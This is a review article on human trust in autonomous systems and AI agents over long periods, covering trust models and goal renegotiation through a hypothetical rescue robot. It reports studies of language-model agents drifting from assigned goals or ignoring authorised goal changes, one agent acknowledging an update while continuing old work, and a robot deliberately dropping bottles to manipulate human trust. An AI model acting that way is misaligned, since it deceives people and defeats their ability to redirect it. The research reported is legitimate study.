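# Trust between people and autonomous systems over long periods, and what happens when goals change

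## What trust, reliance and goal change mean here

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal for some time without step-by-step instruction. Examples include ships' autopilots, search robots, self-driving cars and AI agents, which are programs built on language models that write software or gather information for hours. People who work with autonomous systems cannot watch everything the systems do, so they have to judge how far to leave them alone. They make that judgement repeatedly, with more experience each time and sometimes for a different task.

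Most research on that judgement is in human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together, where the subject is called trust. Much of it is about whether an operator trusts a machine to do a fixed job. Over a long period, the job may change as people learn new things or priorities shift, and the system then has to pursue a different goal.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

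The standard definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. An "agent" here can be a person or a machine. Lee and See trace the idea to Thomas Sheridan, who argued in 1975 that trust might govern people's dealings with automation as it does their dealings with one another. Because trust is an attitude, an observer cannot simply infer it from what a person does. People also trust a robot for a particular purpose, so when a crew changes what it wants from the robot, whether they trust it becomes to some extent an open question again.

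Reliance is a person's behaviour, such as delegating a task, approving a proposal or not checking the result. Lee and See put several steps between trust and reliance, using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

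People also rely on systems they do not trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who thought AI systems were prone to error but relied on them anyway, because they were available at two in the morning and asking them carried no risk of embarrassment. The same students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided consulting them. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is. In the *Developer Survey 2026* by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. In a separate question about trust, 48% said they trusted its output when they could easily verify it, and 6.6% said they trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. These figures do not identify individuals who rely on AI without trusting it, but they show that heavy use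 does not require unconditional trust.

Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds ability and distrust when trust falls short. Calibration can fail when a system's ability drops but trust stays the same, as seems to have happened on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the events in a *Safety Recommendation* (1997). About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the antenna cable of its satellite positioning receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, an estimate of position from speed and heading, and the autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current. An alarm sounded for one second in a room behind the bridge, but the main display looked the same as before. More than a day later, the ship ran aground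 off Nantucket with 1,509 people aboard, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

The NTSB blamed "overreliance", which describes conduct, but one officer's explanation also concerns attitude. He said he had not confirmed a buoy by eye because he saw nothing on the console that made him think he needed to. His trust suited the system as it had worked for the first 52 minutes of the voyage.

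Researchers do not always measure these concepts separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of measures, distinguishes trust, a general impression of a system, from reliance, which varies from case to case. Yet *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that experiments test calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow a system's predictions. That count alone does not show whether users were right to follow the system. It would have been the same for the officers of the *Royal Majesty* as for officers whose instruments were working.

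### A twelve-hour search

In a hypothetical case, an earthquake has damaged a five-storey office building, and at six in the evening a rescue team sends in a tracked robot for a twelve-hour search. The robot must map every floor so that crews can enter safely at dawn, and it must help any survivor it finds. Nobody has ranked these two goals because nobody expects them to conflict. The robot must ask its operator before it enters a stairwell. A second crew takes over at midnight.

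At one in the morning, the robot finds a woman on the third floor who can walk but cannot see her way through the dust. Guiding her out would take most of an hour and use so much battery that the robot could not finish mapping the east wing by dawn, and there may be other people there. The robot has gas readings from the corridor that nobody outside has seen. A structural engineer has told the commander that the east wing may collapse before morning, but nobody has told the robot.

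In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) describe a similar dilemma, in which a robot can either keep surveying a target building or help evacuate a civilian. Ideally, they would have the robot pass the decision to a human teammate. That requires a working radio link and a teammate with time to think.

### Four time scales

The search lasts one shift, while people use other systems for months. Different things can change over these periods, so a finding about trust over one length of time may not hold over another.

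| Time scale | The person's knowledge | The system's ability | The situation | The goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a task | The operator sees the robot misjudge a doorway | Dust clouds a camera, then clears | Smoke enters a corridor | "Check this room" becomes "wait here" |
| Across a shift of some hours | The operator learns which rubble the robot handles badly | The battery runs down | A survivor turns up; a wing weakens | Guiding the survivor comes before the map |
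| Across repeated sessions | The team compares one search with another | Engineers repair or update the robot between searches | The building and the crew are different | The team adds a gas survey to every search |
| Across months | New members know the robot only by reputation | Parts wear out, or a new model replaces the old one | The service faces other kinds of disaster | The service wants the robot for finding people, no longer for mapping |

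Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely trust follows a system's ability from moment to moment. When temporal specificity is low, trust reflects only long-term changes, so an operator would keep trusting the robot's reports while dust covered its camera. They also distinguish acute failures, after which a system regains its earlier ability, from chronic failures, which are permanent. An operator who sees a single error often cannot tell which kind it is.

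Knowledge also doesn't always accumulate with time. The midnight crew starts without most of what the evening crew has learned. A programmer who has used an AI agent for six months may have used several different models under one name, and what the first model did well is weak evidence of what the last one will do well.

### Four kinds of change, and drift

Goal renegotiation means changing what the system is to achieve, or how it ranks competing aims, during operation and with the other party's knowledge and agreement. The simplest form is a new goal. In an example from *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026), two software agents are repairing a fictional water network when an authorised update changes their task to delivering bottled water. After the update, they must still keep off a protected route. So even a new goal seldom replaces everything, and whoever receives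 it has to work out which old obligations still apply.

A new ranking keeps the same goals but changes which one takes priority when they conflict. The rescue team needs this kind of change at one in the morning, since its brief already covers both the map and the survivor.

People can also change how the work is done without changing the goals. A norm is a shared expectation about how to do the work. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) lists the expectations that a team of people and agents needs: what to delegate, what to review, how to verify it, and who should do so. If the commander tells the robot to report only signs of life instead of describing every empty room, the team has a new norm but the same goals.

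A new division of authority changes who decides. Engineers call it variable autonomy when decisions move between person and system during a task. Webb and Hunt describe a range from full autonomy for well-understood work, such as searching a building, to remote control for morally difficult situations, and they want teams to set the conditions for moving along it in advance. For example, the operator might take over the steering once the robot has found the woman, or the commander might let the robot decide what to do about the next survivor. This kind of change overlaps with the previous one. If the robot no longer has to ask before entering a stairwell, the team has changed a norm and also handed over a small decision.

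Goal drift occurs when a system departs from the agreed goal without anyone agreeing to the change. Suppose the robot's route planner favours wide corridors, and by four in the morning the robot has mapped those twice and skipped the collapsed offices where survivors are more likely to be. It is no longer doing what the team sent it to do.

The *Technical Report* (2025) by Arike and colleagues on language-model agents defines drift as a tendency to deviate over time from the goal in the original instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), by Menon, Saebo and colleagues, reuses that report's simulation, in which an agent manages a stock portfolio for profit or for low emissions and receives news and messages that push it toward the other goal. Its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/T, where A is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it,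 and T is the whole budget. The score is 0 when the whole budget is in stocks that serve the goal and 1 when it is all in stocks that work against it. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near 0. Several drifted more when they took over the portfolio and record of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted.

When people are free to change the goal, drift should be measured against the current goal, not the "original" one in these definitions. Otherwise, an agent that obeyed an authorised change would count as drifting, and one that ignored it would count as steady. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues ran a model for 15 steps with profit as its goal, rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions, and ran it for ten more. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released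 in 2025, consistently failed to take up the new goal, which counts as drift by this measure.

An agent can also keep pursuing an old goal because it hasn't received the update. In Kim and colleagues' example, one agent replies "Understood" to the update but spends its next turn on the old repair, while another continues the repair because it is cut off from communication. An onlooker sees both doing the same obsolete work, but only the first had an opportunity to stop. A team that overlooked this difference would lose trust in the second agent because of a communication failure.

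### The assumption of a shared goal

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, states, "Most team, AI, and automation trust literature assumes a shared goal." The committee based this on its reading of the field, mainly with military operations in mind, and did not count studies. The assumption does little harm in a short experiment, because the experimenter states the goal and the session ends before the goal can become outdated. The remaining question is whether the machine can do the task well.

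The assumption is more likely to fail the longer an operation lasts, because goals have more time to diverge. The National Academies committee described several ways this can happen. New information can put one unit's aims in conflict with another's. An AI system may act on a wider range of information than the person working with it has, so that the person distrusts it even though it performs well. Conditions may also move away from those the system was trained for, which the committee calls concept drift. In the damaged building, the robot's gas readings and the engineer's warning to the commander support different next steps by one in the morning.

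Everyone wants to get people out alive, but they don't agree on whether the robot should turn left or right. Exchanging what they know would remove some of the conflict, if the radio held. Even with every reading in front of her, though, the commander would still have to decide how much risk to unknown people in the east wing is worth taking for the woman on the third floor.

Lindley and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, argue that in long work spread over many people and sessions, the written goals, plans and roles stay the same while their significance changes. They describe a cycle in which collaborators build a shared understanding of the work, act on it, and rebuild it after it drifts. This drift in understanding is different from an agent's goal drift. They present two qualitative studies of teams and their own experience as illustration, and have not yet tested the argument prospectively.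 The same thing could happen to the midnight crew, who read "map every floor" in the brief without the reason for it. If the commander cancels the dawn entry, the instruction stays in the brief even though the reason for it is gone.

Other papers on human-AI teams reach similar conclusions, though more by argument than by experiment. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) argues that teams need to keep adjusting their strategies and roles as goals change. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) argues that agreeing on predefined task goals is no longer enough, because the way an agent makes decisions may itself change and has to stay consistent with what people intend.

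### Three views and four questions

Researchers disagree about what long-term trust is, so they would look for different things on the third floor. Some think people learn trust from a record of successes and failures, and some of them describe that learning with formal models. On this view, the crew's trust at one in the morning depends on how the first seven hours have gone. Others see trust as a working relationship in which people and systems negotiate goals, and the National Academies' research proposals are closer to this view. These researchers would look at how the robot and crew settle the conflict between the map and the survivor. Webb and Hunt hold a third view, that the team must keep trust sufficient for the task at hand. Leading a frightened woman through the dark may require more trust than mapping empty rooms, and the team can either build that trust or take the controls so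 that it needs less.

The three views differ on four questions. Does trust settle over hours, weeks and months? Does people's growing reliance on a system show trust or fading attention? How do goals and norms change during operation, and who may change them? Does changing the goals strengthen or weaken trust?

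## The view that trust is learned from a record of successes and failures

On this view, each success raises a person's trust in a robot and each failure lowers it, and the result is an estimate of how well the robot will do next time. By one in the morning, a crew that started at midnight has watched the robot for an hour, while a colleague who stayed on from the evening shift has watched it for seven, so they may trust it to different degrees.

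The main strength of this view is that researchers can test it. They can write the rule as an equation, feed in a machine's successes and failures, and compare the output with the trust people report. Performance also seems to be the right thing to count. *When To Seek Help* (2024) cites earlier work in which a robot's reliability, performance and design influenced trust most, followed by the task and surroundings, and then the person's own traits.

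### The pasteurisation plant

The modelling began with an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), each person completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. A pump had faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

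Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, describe the faults differently. A pump failed for one trial on one day and for every trial on another day. The length of a fault matters because people may recover differently from a passing fault than from a lasting one.

Lee and Moray fitted a time-series equation to the ratings. In Dekarske and colleagues' notation, it is:

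Trust(t) = φ₁·Trust(t−1) + A₁·Performance(t) + A₁·φ₂·Performance(t−1) + A₂·Fault(t) + A₂·φ₃·Fault(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 is the previous one. Performance is the plant's output, Fault represents a pump fault, and a(t) is random variation. φ₁ sets how much trust carries over from the previous trial, and A₂ is negative because faults reduce trust.

The equation implies that trust recovers gradually after a fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is zero, and a fault lowers trust by two points. If the pump works again on the next trial and output is unaffected, the loss shrinks to 1.2 points, then 0.7, then 0.4. If the fault persists, each trial adds a new loss to what remains of the old ones, and trust settles five points lower than it would have without the fault. The equation counts output separately from faults, so an operator who learns to keep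 production up despite the broken pump can regain some trust in the system before anyone repairs it.

The equation goes back only one trial. Raeth and Reising (1998) report Moray's explanation in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report. He found that adding results from two or three trials back did not improve the fit. In that experiment, then, the previous trial's trust and events already captured whatever older trials could add to the prediction.

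The experiment's instructions may have made trust look more dependent on performance than it is. According to Dekarske and colleagues, the instructions asked people to assess "the plant's performance" by its predictability and dependability and by their faith and trust in it. People told to rate trust as an aspect of performance will tend to give ratings that follow performance.

### Three regularities

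Later models are based on three regularities. A person's trust depends on its previous level, failures affect it more than successes do, and it stabilizes as the person keeps working with the same system.

Yang and colleagues tested how much failures affect trust in an automated aid. In their experiment, 75 people studied 150 pictures and then took a 40-trial memory test. In each trial they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received advice from the aid, and chose again. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. After learning whether their final answer was correct, people rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

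Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. The fairest comparison is between trials in which the person was right both before and after the advice, because only the aid's performance differed. In those trials, wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 points, about three times the 1.2 points by which correct advice raised it.

The aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on the size of these steps. It did affect people's final level of trust, because a less reliable aid produced more downward steps. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. Nobody had told the participants how reliable their aid was. This is strong evidence for the view, since many small reactions to single events added up to a level of trust that rose with the aid's reliability.

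Other settings show a similar pattern. In a driving study, *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), trust rose gradually while the automation was reliable, fell sharply when it became less reliable, and rose slowly once reliability returned. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which the first robot failure reduced trust more than later ones did, as we would expect if trust settles as people gain experience.

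### A model that counts weighted evidence

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built all three regularities into a single rule. They represent trust with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. One can think of α as the weight of evidence in the robot's favour and β as the weight of evidence against it. The predicted level of trust is the average of the distribution:

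trust = α/(α+β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount, w_f, to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's impression before the first task. All four numbers can differ from person to person, so the model allows for people who start out suspicious or whose trust drops especially sharply after a failure.

The first regularity holds because each update starts from the previous α and β. To derive the other two, let D = α+β, the total weight of evidence so far. A success raises trust by w_s·β/(D(D+w_s)), and a failure lowers it by w_f·α/(D(D+w_f)). When α and β are about equal, a failure therefore changes trust more than a success does if w_f is larger than w_s. D grows with every task, so both kinds of change get smaller over time and trust settles.

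It is also possible to work out where trust settles. Suppose the robot succeeds on a fixed proportion r of its tasks. After n tasks it has had about r·n successes and (1−r)·n failures, so α has grown by r·n·w_s and β by (1−r)·n·w_f. As n increases, these amounts swamp the starting impression, and n cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. The long-run level is:

r·w_s/(r·w_s+(1−r)·w_f)

If successes and failures have equal weight, this equals r. Guo and Yang illustrate their model with w_s = 20 and w_f = 50. At those weights, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.78, and trust in one that succeeds 70% of the time settles at 0.48. A robot must succeed on about 96% of tasks for trust to reach 0.9. A trust rating is not a probability of success, so these figures alone do not show distrust in Lee and See's sense. But someone who used such a rating as a forecast would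 underestimate the robot however long they worked with it.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with 39 people, who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones flagged possible threats with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%. Each person did 100 trials in about an hour and reported their trust after each trial. To predict one person's trust, they learned typical values of the four numbers from the other 38 people and adjusted them to that person's first ten reports.

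Guo and Yang's model had an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model on the same data. Guo and Yang think their model did better partly because its adjustments to trust get smaller with experience, while in the older model a failure lowers trust by the same amount on the first trial as on the hundredth.

The error of 0.072 was obtained with the person reporting their trust every ten trials, which the model uses to correct itself. With a report every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. The test therefore shows that the model can fill the gaps between reports, but not that a robot could predict a person's trust over a whole shift from the first few minutes.

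The model also predicted some people's trust better than others', and Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust in line with the drones' performance and then settled. "Oscillators" swung widely throughout. The four "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost regardless of what the drones did. Guo and Yang sorted people by their average trust and the size of the model's error, so people counted as "Bayesian" partly because the model fit them. The types describe the model's limits well, but they are weaker evidence that people fall into three natural kinds.

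### A short record and a long one

Suppose one member of the midnight crew has seen the robot search ten rooms without a mistake, while the colleague from the evening shift has seen it search a hundred. Both started with a trust of 0.5 (α = β = 100), and both have Guo and Yang's illustrative weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Then the robot reports an empty room as occupied.

| | After 10 successes | After 100 successes |
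|---|---|---|
| α and β | 300 and 100 | 2,100 and 100 |
| Trust before the failure | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Trust after one failure | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Successes needed to restore trust | 8 | 53 |

The failure barely affects the colleague's trust, but that trust takes far longer to recover than the newcomer's because it depends on the ratio of α to β. The failure raises β by half for both people, from 100 to 150. To restore the old ratio, α must also grow by half, an increase of 150 for the newcomer and 1,050 for the colleague. Each success adds 20 to α, so the newcomer needs 8 successes and the colleague needs 53.

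Recovery time can therefore be a misleading measure over long periods. A researcher who counted the trials needed to regain the old level would conclude that the failure had reduced the colleague's trust more, when the newcomer had lost about four times as much. The example also shows how two people can watch the same mistake and disagree about what to do next without either reasoning badly.

### Inferring trust from behaviour

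An operator guiding a robot through rubble cannot fill in a trust questionnaire after every room. Some researchers therefore treat trust as a hidden state that a program can estimate from what people do.

The best-known example is the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which Xu (2016) describes in detail in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*. Xu studied people who supervised a robot and sometimes took over the controls to help it. Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, list the evidence that OPTIMo uses: whether the robot succeeded, whether the person intervened, whether the person said they had gained or lost trust, and occasional ratings of trust itself. OPTIMo assigns a probability to each possible level of trust. It updates these probabilities at each moment, first from the robot's latest performance and then from what the person did.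 Each user has a separately trained version, because people differ in how quickly they take over when the robot falters.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows how the correction works. Suppose trust can only be high or low, and the program gives an 80% probability that it is high. The operator takes over 10% of the time when trust is high and 50% of the time when it is low. The probability that trust is high and the operator takes over is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that trust is low and the operator takes over is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the operator takes over, the program lowers its probability that trust is high to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10), or about 44%. If the operator leaves the robot alone, the program raises it to about 88%.

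OPTIMo had an error of 0.139 in Guo and Yang's comparison, almost twice that of their own model. However, Guo and Yang removed the information about interventions so that all the models used the same data. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well OPTIMo works with the information it was built to use.

A robot that can estimate a person's trust can also plan around it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had people and a robot clear a table that held three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. When the robot reached for something, the person could let it proceed or step in. The team earned 3 points if the robot moved the glass safely, lost 9 if it broke the glass, and earned nothing if the person stepped in. To earn the most points, a person should therefore have let the robot take the glass only if they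 thought it would succeed more than 75% of the time. The team lost no points for a dropped bottle, so even a distrustful person could let the robot try to move one.

The robot's program calculated that it should move the bottles first and leave the glass until trust had grown. In tests with 201 people online and 20 with a real robot, people intervened significantly less often with this plan than when the robot started with the most valuable object. Chen and colleagues describe trust as a compact summary of everything that has happened between the person and the robot. The summary lets the robot plan without reasoning about the entire history, which would become unmanageable over a long collaboration.

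When Chen and colleagues made the robot likely to break the glass, the robot sometimes dropped bottles on purpose, so that an overtrusting person would step in when it reached for the glass. This improved the calibration of trust, but through a kind of deception. The model assumes that people do not expect the robot to mislead them deliberately, but someone who discovered the trick would have good reason to start expecting it.

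Hidden-state models remain in use. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), trust is either high or low, and the program infers which from whether a person lets a robot make a delivery or takes control. The level of trust depends on the outcome of the last delivery and on how the robot responded to any failure. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for estimating trust while people use an AI system, turns counts into a Beta distribution as Guo and Yang's model does, but it counts how often the user accepts or rejects advice rather than what the robot does.

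That choice can make such models inaccurate when people's reliance on a system differs from their trust in it. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed kept using AI systems they considered prone to error, so a program that counted their accepted answers would overestimate their trust. Yang and colleagues note earlier findings that people take manual control when their confidence in their own ability exceeds their trust in the automation. An operator may therefore intervene because her own skill has improved, rather than because she trusts the automation less. Occasional questions about trust help to separate these explanations, which is a good reason for OPTIMo to include them.

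### Records longer than an hour

The experiments behind these models were short. The picture test lasted about half an hour and the drone experiment about an hour. Lee and Moray's experiment was spread over three days but had only 60 trials. Guo and Yang acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge assuming that the robot's ability stays constant and that the person learns at once whether each task succeeded.

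A trust model without forgetting can give absurd results when ability changes. Suppose the robot's main sensor breaks after the hundred successes in the table, and the robot then fails at every task. Each failure adds 50 to β, so the colleague's trust takes 40 failures to fall to 0.5, and few people would wait that long. The same problem arises when a software company replaces the model behind an AI agent.

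The natural reply is to discount old evidence. Suppose we multiply α and β by 0.95 before each update, so that a result from 14 tasks ago counts about half as much as a new one. After a hundred successes, seven failures in a row now push trust below 0.5. In the 1990s, Raeth and Reising made a related change to Lee and Moray's model, replacing the single previous trial with a weighted average of recent ones. They did so because they thought it necessary for pilots in combat, not because new data required it.

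However, discounting caps the total weight of evidence, so the steps stop shrinking. With the same weights and discount, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time earns an average trust of about 0.78, but each new failure still lowers that trust by about 0.08, even after years of work together. A model that discounts old evidence quickly enough to respond to a broken sensor will therefore lower trust too much after ordinary mistakes. To avoid this, it would have to distinguish a change in the robot from a run of bad luck, as the operator must when deciding whether a failure is acute or chronic.

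Little is known about how people discount old evidence. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did ten trials with AI assistance on each of three tasks: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, people saw whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The researchers compared 18 possible rules for how these estimates changed. When they tested their method on data simulated from a rule that discounts old evidence, it identified that rule only 4% of the time, because ten trials are too few to detect forgetting.

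The same study gives a more basic reason to doubt that people update steadily. In 67.3% of trials, people did not change their estimate at all. On average, estimates moved about half as far as Bayesian updating would require, but when people did change them, they moved almost the full distance. The average curve may therefore look smooth even if each person's estimate stays the same for long periods and occasionally jumps. People who never changed an estimate in 30 trials had an average error of 0.295 at both the beginning and the end, while the error of the others fell from 0.305 to 0.211, so the first group did not stay put simply because they were right from the start. Biswas and colleagues caution that people may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to move the slider. The study measured beliefs about accuracy, which are only one part of trust.

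Dekarske and colleagues looked at changing ability more directly. Eighty people searched a grid for hidden targets alongside three automated searchers, which reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets they found. One group worked with searchers of different ability in quick succession, while the other worked with one level of ability for 21 trials at a time. In both groups, a model that included earlier trials predicted trust better than one that used only the current searcher's ability. But the model fitted to the first group predicted the second group's trust slightly worse than the simpler model did. The order in which people see good and bad performance seems to matter, and a model fitted to one order may not predict trust well in another.

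Another difficulty is that people learn only from failures they notice. For more than a day, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did not recognise any sign that the satellite receiver had failed, so by their own record it was still succeeding. Trust can make this worse if people monitor a robot less as they trust it more, as Zahedi and Sreedharan assume in their planning model. A good record would then reduce the chance that anyone sees the next failure, and the record would become less accurate just as people came to depend on it.

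Trust also responds to events that are neither successes nor failures. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's failure to deliver materials lowered average trust by 19.5 points to 57.0. The robot then showed a sad face and apologised, and trust rose to 65.6 before it had any further success. Yang and colleagues found that wrong advice lowered trust in the aid more when the person's final answer was also wrong than when the person ignored the advice and answered correctly, even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases.

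Modellers can answer by adding inputs. The 2025 delivery model includes the robot's response to a failure, and *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) replaces success or failure with a continuous score during the task. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) review 101 models published from 2013 to 2023 and argue that the field must go beyond fixed measures of performance to include reciprocity, repair and social signals. These additions make the models more realistic but weaken the claim that a record of successes and failures is enough.

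A change of goal is harder to accommodate, because success can only be defined relative to a goal. Chen and colleagues state that the person and the robot in their model share one measure of performance, and only some later models allow their measures to differ. In the damaged building, suppose the robot stops mapping the east wing so that it can guide the woman out. This is a failure and adds to β if the goal is the map, but it is a success and adds to α if the goal is to save the survivor. If the commander takes the controls to send the robot to her, a program like OPTIMo could count the intervention as evidence of lost trust, even though only the commander's goal has changed.

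Keeping a separate record for each goal would leave the crew with no record for guiding survivors, so its trust would depend entirely on its initial impression. Carrying over some of the old evidence would help, since a robot that steers well between rooms will probably steer well with someone following it. But the hundred mapped rooms are much weaker evidence about whether it will consult the commander before it abandons the map.

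## The view that trust is a working relationship in which goals are negotiated

Models that count successes and failures describe only how the robot's performance changes the person's trust. Chiou (2016) notes in *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* that Lee and See also thought of trust in automation as one-sided, because a machine does not trust the person back. John Lee, who ran the pasteurisation experiment with Moray and wrote the standard definition of trust with See, has since changed his emphasis. In 2021 he and Erin Chiou argued that machines increasingly work beside people instead of under them. In such work, a machine's ability to adapt and to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than its reliability.

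Chiou and John Lee want designers to support a process of trusting, in which the person and the machine keep adjusting to each other. They do not think designers should maximize people's trust in a machine or treat calibration as the final aim. The machine therefore needs responsivity, which the National Academies committee, quoting them, defines as "the degree to which the automation effectively adapts to the person and situation".

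They give two arguments that calibration is not enough. The first is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine have the same strengths and weaknesses. Suppose the operator and the robot both misjudge doorways in thick dust. An operator with perfectly calibrated trust knows the robot is unreliable there, but she gains nothing by taking over because she would do no better. The second is that relying on the weaker partner can be sensible. The operator might need to talk to the woman on the third floor, and so let the robot map a corridor that she could map better by remote control. An experimenter who compared only their mapping skills would call this overreliance.

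A defender of calibration could accept both arguments, because they concern reliance, which Lee and See had already separated from trust by several steps. The operator still needs to know how well the robot works in dust before she can decide whether to leave it alone. So calibrated trust remains useful, but it isn't enough to determine what she should do.

### Four concepts

Chiou and John Lee build their framework from four concepts: situation, semiotics, strategy and sequence. The situation is the set of choices open to each party and what each party gets from every combination of those choices. At one in the morning, for example, the robot can guide the woman out or keep mapping, and how good either choice is depends partly on what the commander does.

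Semiotics, the study of signs, here covers how each party reads the other's behaviour. A robot that halts at a stairwell may have broken down or may be waiting for permission, and the operator can't tell which from the halt alone. In a hospital simulation that Chiou built, people saw the state of a neighbouring hospital's waiting room only as green, yellow or red. When the automated agent running that hospital refused to lend them a nurse, they had to guess how badly the hospital needed the nurse.

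Strategy is how a party behaves across many situations. Chiou takes three kinds from a study of hospital emergency departments. A department with a defensive strategy protects itself at the expense of others, for instance by borrowing staff before it needs them. One with an autonomous strategy does its own work and keeps exchanges to a minimum, and one with a cooperative strategy helps create a pool that everyone can draw on. A search robot would be following a defensive strategy if it occupied the best radio channel all night in case it needed it.

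Sequence is the order in which exchanges happen. In Chiou's first experiment, people exchanged more staff with a cooperative agent if they had first worked with a less cooperative one, even though the cooperative agent followed the same rules in both cases. Chiou suggests that the less cooperative agent had lowered people's expectations, which the cooperative agent then exceeded.

### Coordination and cooperation

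The framework separates two problems that people often call teamwork. The first, coordination, is about the timing or arrangement of joint decisions. Suppose the robot is bringing the woman down and a paramedic will meet them at the bottom of either the north or the south stairs. Nobody minds which, as long as the robot and the paramedic choose the same one. A short message solves the problem, and nobody has to give anything up.

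Cooperation is harder, because the parties' own goals differ from the joint goal and someone has to accept less. Chiou and John Lee show where this happens by using a situation structure, a table borrowed from social psychology that usually has two choices for each party.

Suppose the crew has one spare battery, which the commander is saving for the floodlights at the casualty post. She now cares most about getting the woman out. The robot's planner still gives the map the most weight, as it did at six in the evening. A fresh battery would let the robot check the east wing twice. In each cell, the first number is how good the result is by the commander's goals and the second is how good it is by the robot's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The numbers are invented.

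| | Robot guides the woman out | Robot keeps mapping |
|---|---|---|
| **Commander gives up the battery** | 3, 3: the woman gets out, and the robot maps the east wing and rechecks part of it | 1, 4: the woman waits, the lights fail, and the robot maps the east wing twice |
| **Commander keeps the battery** | 4, 1: the woman gets out, the lights stay on, and the east wing stays unmapped | 2, 2: the woman waits, the lights stay on, and the robot just finishes the map |

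Whatever the robot does, the commander does better by keeping the battery (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). The robot likewise does better by its own goals if it keeps mapping, whatever she does. If each follows its own ranking, they end up in the bottom right cell with 2 each, although both would prefer the top left cell, where each gets 3.

Only the top left cell requires negotiation. The commander will give up the battery only if she expects the robot to turn back for the woman, but under its current ranking the robot would take the battery and continue mapping. The result therefore depends directly on whether she trusts the robot. In the stairwell example, a message would have been enough, though trust would make the exchange smoother and might help the relationship later.

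A robot has no interests of its own. Its numbers describe a ranking that designers and operators have put into its planner, so the commander could change it. Suppose she adds two points to the robot's score whenever it guides the woman. Guiding now scores 5 against 4 if she gives up the battery, and 3 against 2 if she keeps it, so the robot will turn back in either case. But then she has no reason to give up the battery, so the east wing stays unmapped, and anyone who may be trapped there bears the consequences of her avoiding the negotiation.

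The table leaves out those people and the woman, who has more at stake than anyone. The National Academies committee admits that pairs are a limited unit of study and wants research on larger teams and networks as well. Chiou also warns that real decisions consist of many smaller ones and seldom fit a table this neatly. The commander would not know all the numbers at one in the morning, because the robot has gas readings that she hasn't seen.

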